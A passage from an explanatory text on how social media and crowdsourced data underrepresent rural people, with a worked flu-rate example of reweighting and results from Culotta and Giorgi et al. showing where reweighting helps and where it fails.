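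Some health studies leave out rural places altogether. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2019) used 1.6 billion tweets to estimate health and life satisfaction by county. It included only the 2,041 counties with at least 100 active accounts, which excluded about a third of the country's counties. The missing counties are presumably mostly small and rural. Their exclusion is measured, but any harm to their residents would depend on whether officials relied on the results.

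Even very large datasets can underrepresent rural people. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) analyzed 2.6 billion posts and found higher life satisfaction in rural counties but more happiness in urban ones. The study acknowledges that Twitter overrepresents young, urban and politically engaged people, and that observational data cannot fully resolve the question of who posts. To reduce noise, it gave less weight to counties with imprecise estimates. The weights correlated with population (0.70 for life satisfaction and 0.75 for happiness), so this also reduced the influence of small counties.

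Pokémon Go, a phone game released in 2016, shows how volunteers' choices can affect where people benefit from a commercial product. Players visit real places to collect items, and the developer, Niantic, took many of these places from an earlier game whose players had proposed them. In *The Geography of Pokémon GO*, Colley, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2017) surveyed 375 players in five countries and analyzed the locations of game sites. They found that the game favored urban areas and neighborhoods with smaller minority populations.

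Having fewer places to play is a minor harm, but the researchers measured it in the product itself. The small businesses missing from OpenStreetMap may lose customers, which would matter more, but the field surveys counted missing businesses and did not measure lost sales.

### Reweighting a biased sample

Researchers who want an average, such as a state's flu rate, can correct some of the bias by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, as pollsters have long done. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

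Suppose 40% of a state's residents are rural, but only 10 of the 100 Twitter users in a sample are. Nine of the 90 urban users and three of the 10 rural users report flu.

| Group | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight | Flu reports | Weighted reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 9 | 6 |
| Rural | 40% | 10% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | – | 12 | 18 |

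The raw estimate is 12%, and the weighted estimate is 18%. If the sampled users resemble their neighbors, 10% of urban residents and 30% of rural residents have flu, so the weighted estimate is right.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If one fewer rural user had reported flu, the result would have dropped from 18% to 14%. By the usual formula, this weighted sample of 100 is only as precise as a random sample of 50. According to *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), doubling a group's weight quadruples its contribution to this loss of precision, and no weight can correct for a group with nobody in the sample.

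Culotta (2014), in *Reducing Sampling Bias in Social Media Data for County Health Inference*, tried reweighting on tweets from the 100 most populous US counties. He estimated users' gender from their first names and their race from their profile descriptions, then weighted them to match the census. Reweighting reduced the error in predicting 27 health statistics, such as obesity, by an average of 4.3%, and improved 20 of the 27 predictions. The gain is modest, since a 10% error would typically fall to about 9.6%. His estimates of each county's gender balance had almost no correlation with the census (0.02), so the weights were partly wrong. Because the study covers only populous counties, it can't show whether the method works in rural ones.

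Giorgi and colleagues tested reweighting on many more counties and found that standard methods often made predictions worse. They predicted heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction and poor health from the words in tweets. Without weights, the average correlation between the predictions and the true figures was 0.640. Weighting by education raised it slightly, to 0.648, but weighting by age lowered it to 0.487. Every combination of characteristics they tried with standard methods also lowered the correlation.

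They identified two causes. Software that guesses a person's age from their words tends to guess near the average age in its training data, so it identifies too few older users. Some counties also had only about 100 users to divide among 11 age groups. If 20% of a county's adults are over 65 but the software finds only one such user among 100, that user gets a weight of 20, and their choice of words can distort the whole county's result.

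To fix this, Giorgi and colleagues adjusted the guesses to match national surveys of Twitter users, merged groups with too few people, and moved extreme weights closer to 1. With these changes, weighting by income raised the average correlation to 0.677. Life satisfaction improved most, from 0.445 to 0.542. They picked the best settings after testing many on the same four outcomes, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Still, the results are good evidence that researchers should check weights against known figures before trusting them.

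Reweighting remains common. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) divides the population of each census tract by the number of phone users observed there, then multiplies those users' recorded visits by the result. In a tract with 4,000 residents and 40 observed phones, each visit counts as 100. This corrects the tract's share of the total but assumes that the 40 phone users travel like the other residents. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes that demographic weights do not correct differences within each group.

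Weights also cannot repair an individual prediction. If an algorithm places a farmer's tweet in Chicago, giving the tweet a weight of 4 only makes the mistake count four times. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out in an average, but a rescuer needs the correct location of one person. Changing the predicted location requires a different model or more information about the person. Giving rural examples more influence in training can change the model, but rebalancing the training data did little to improve the text-based algorithm.
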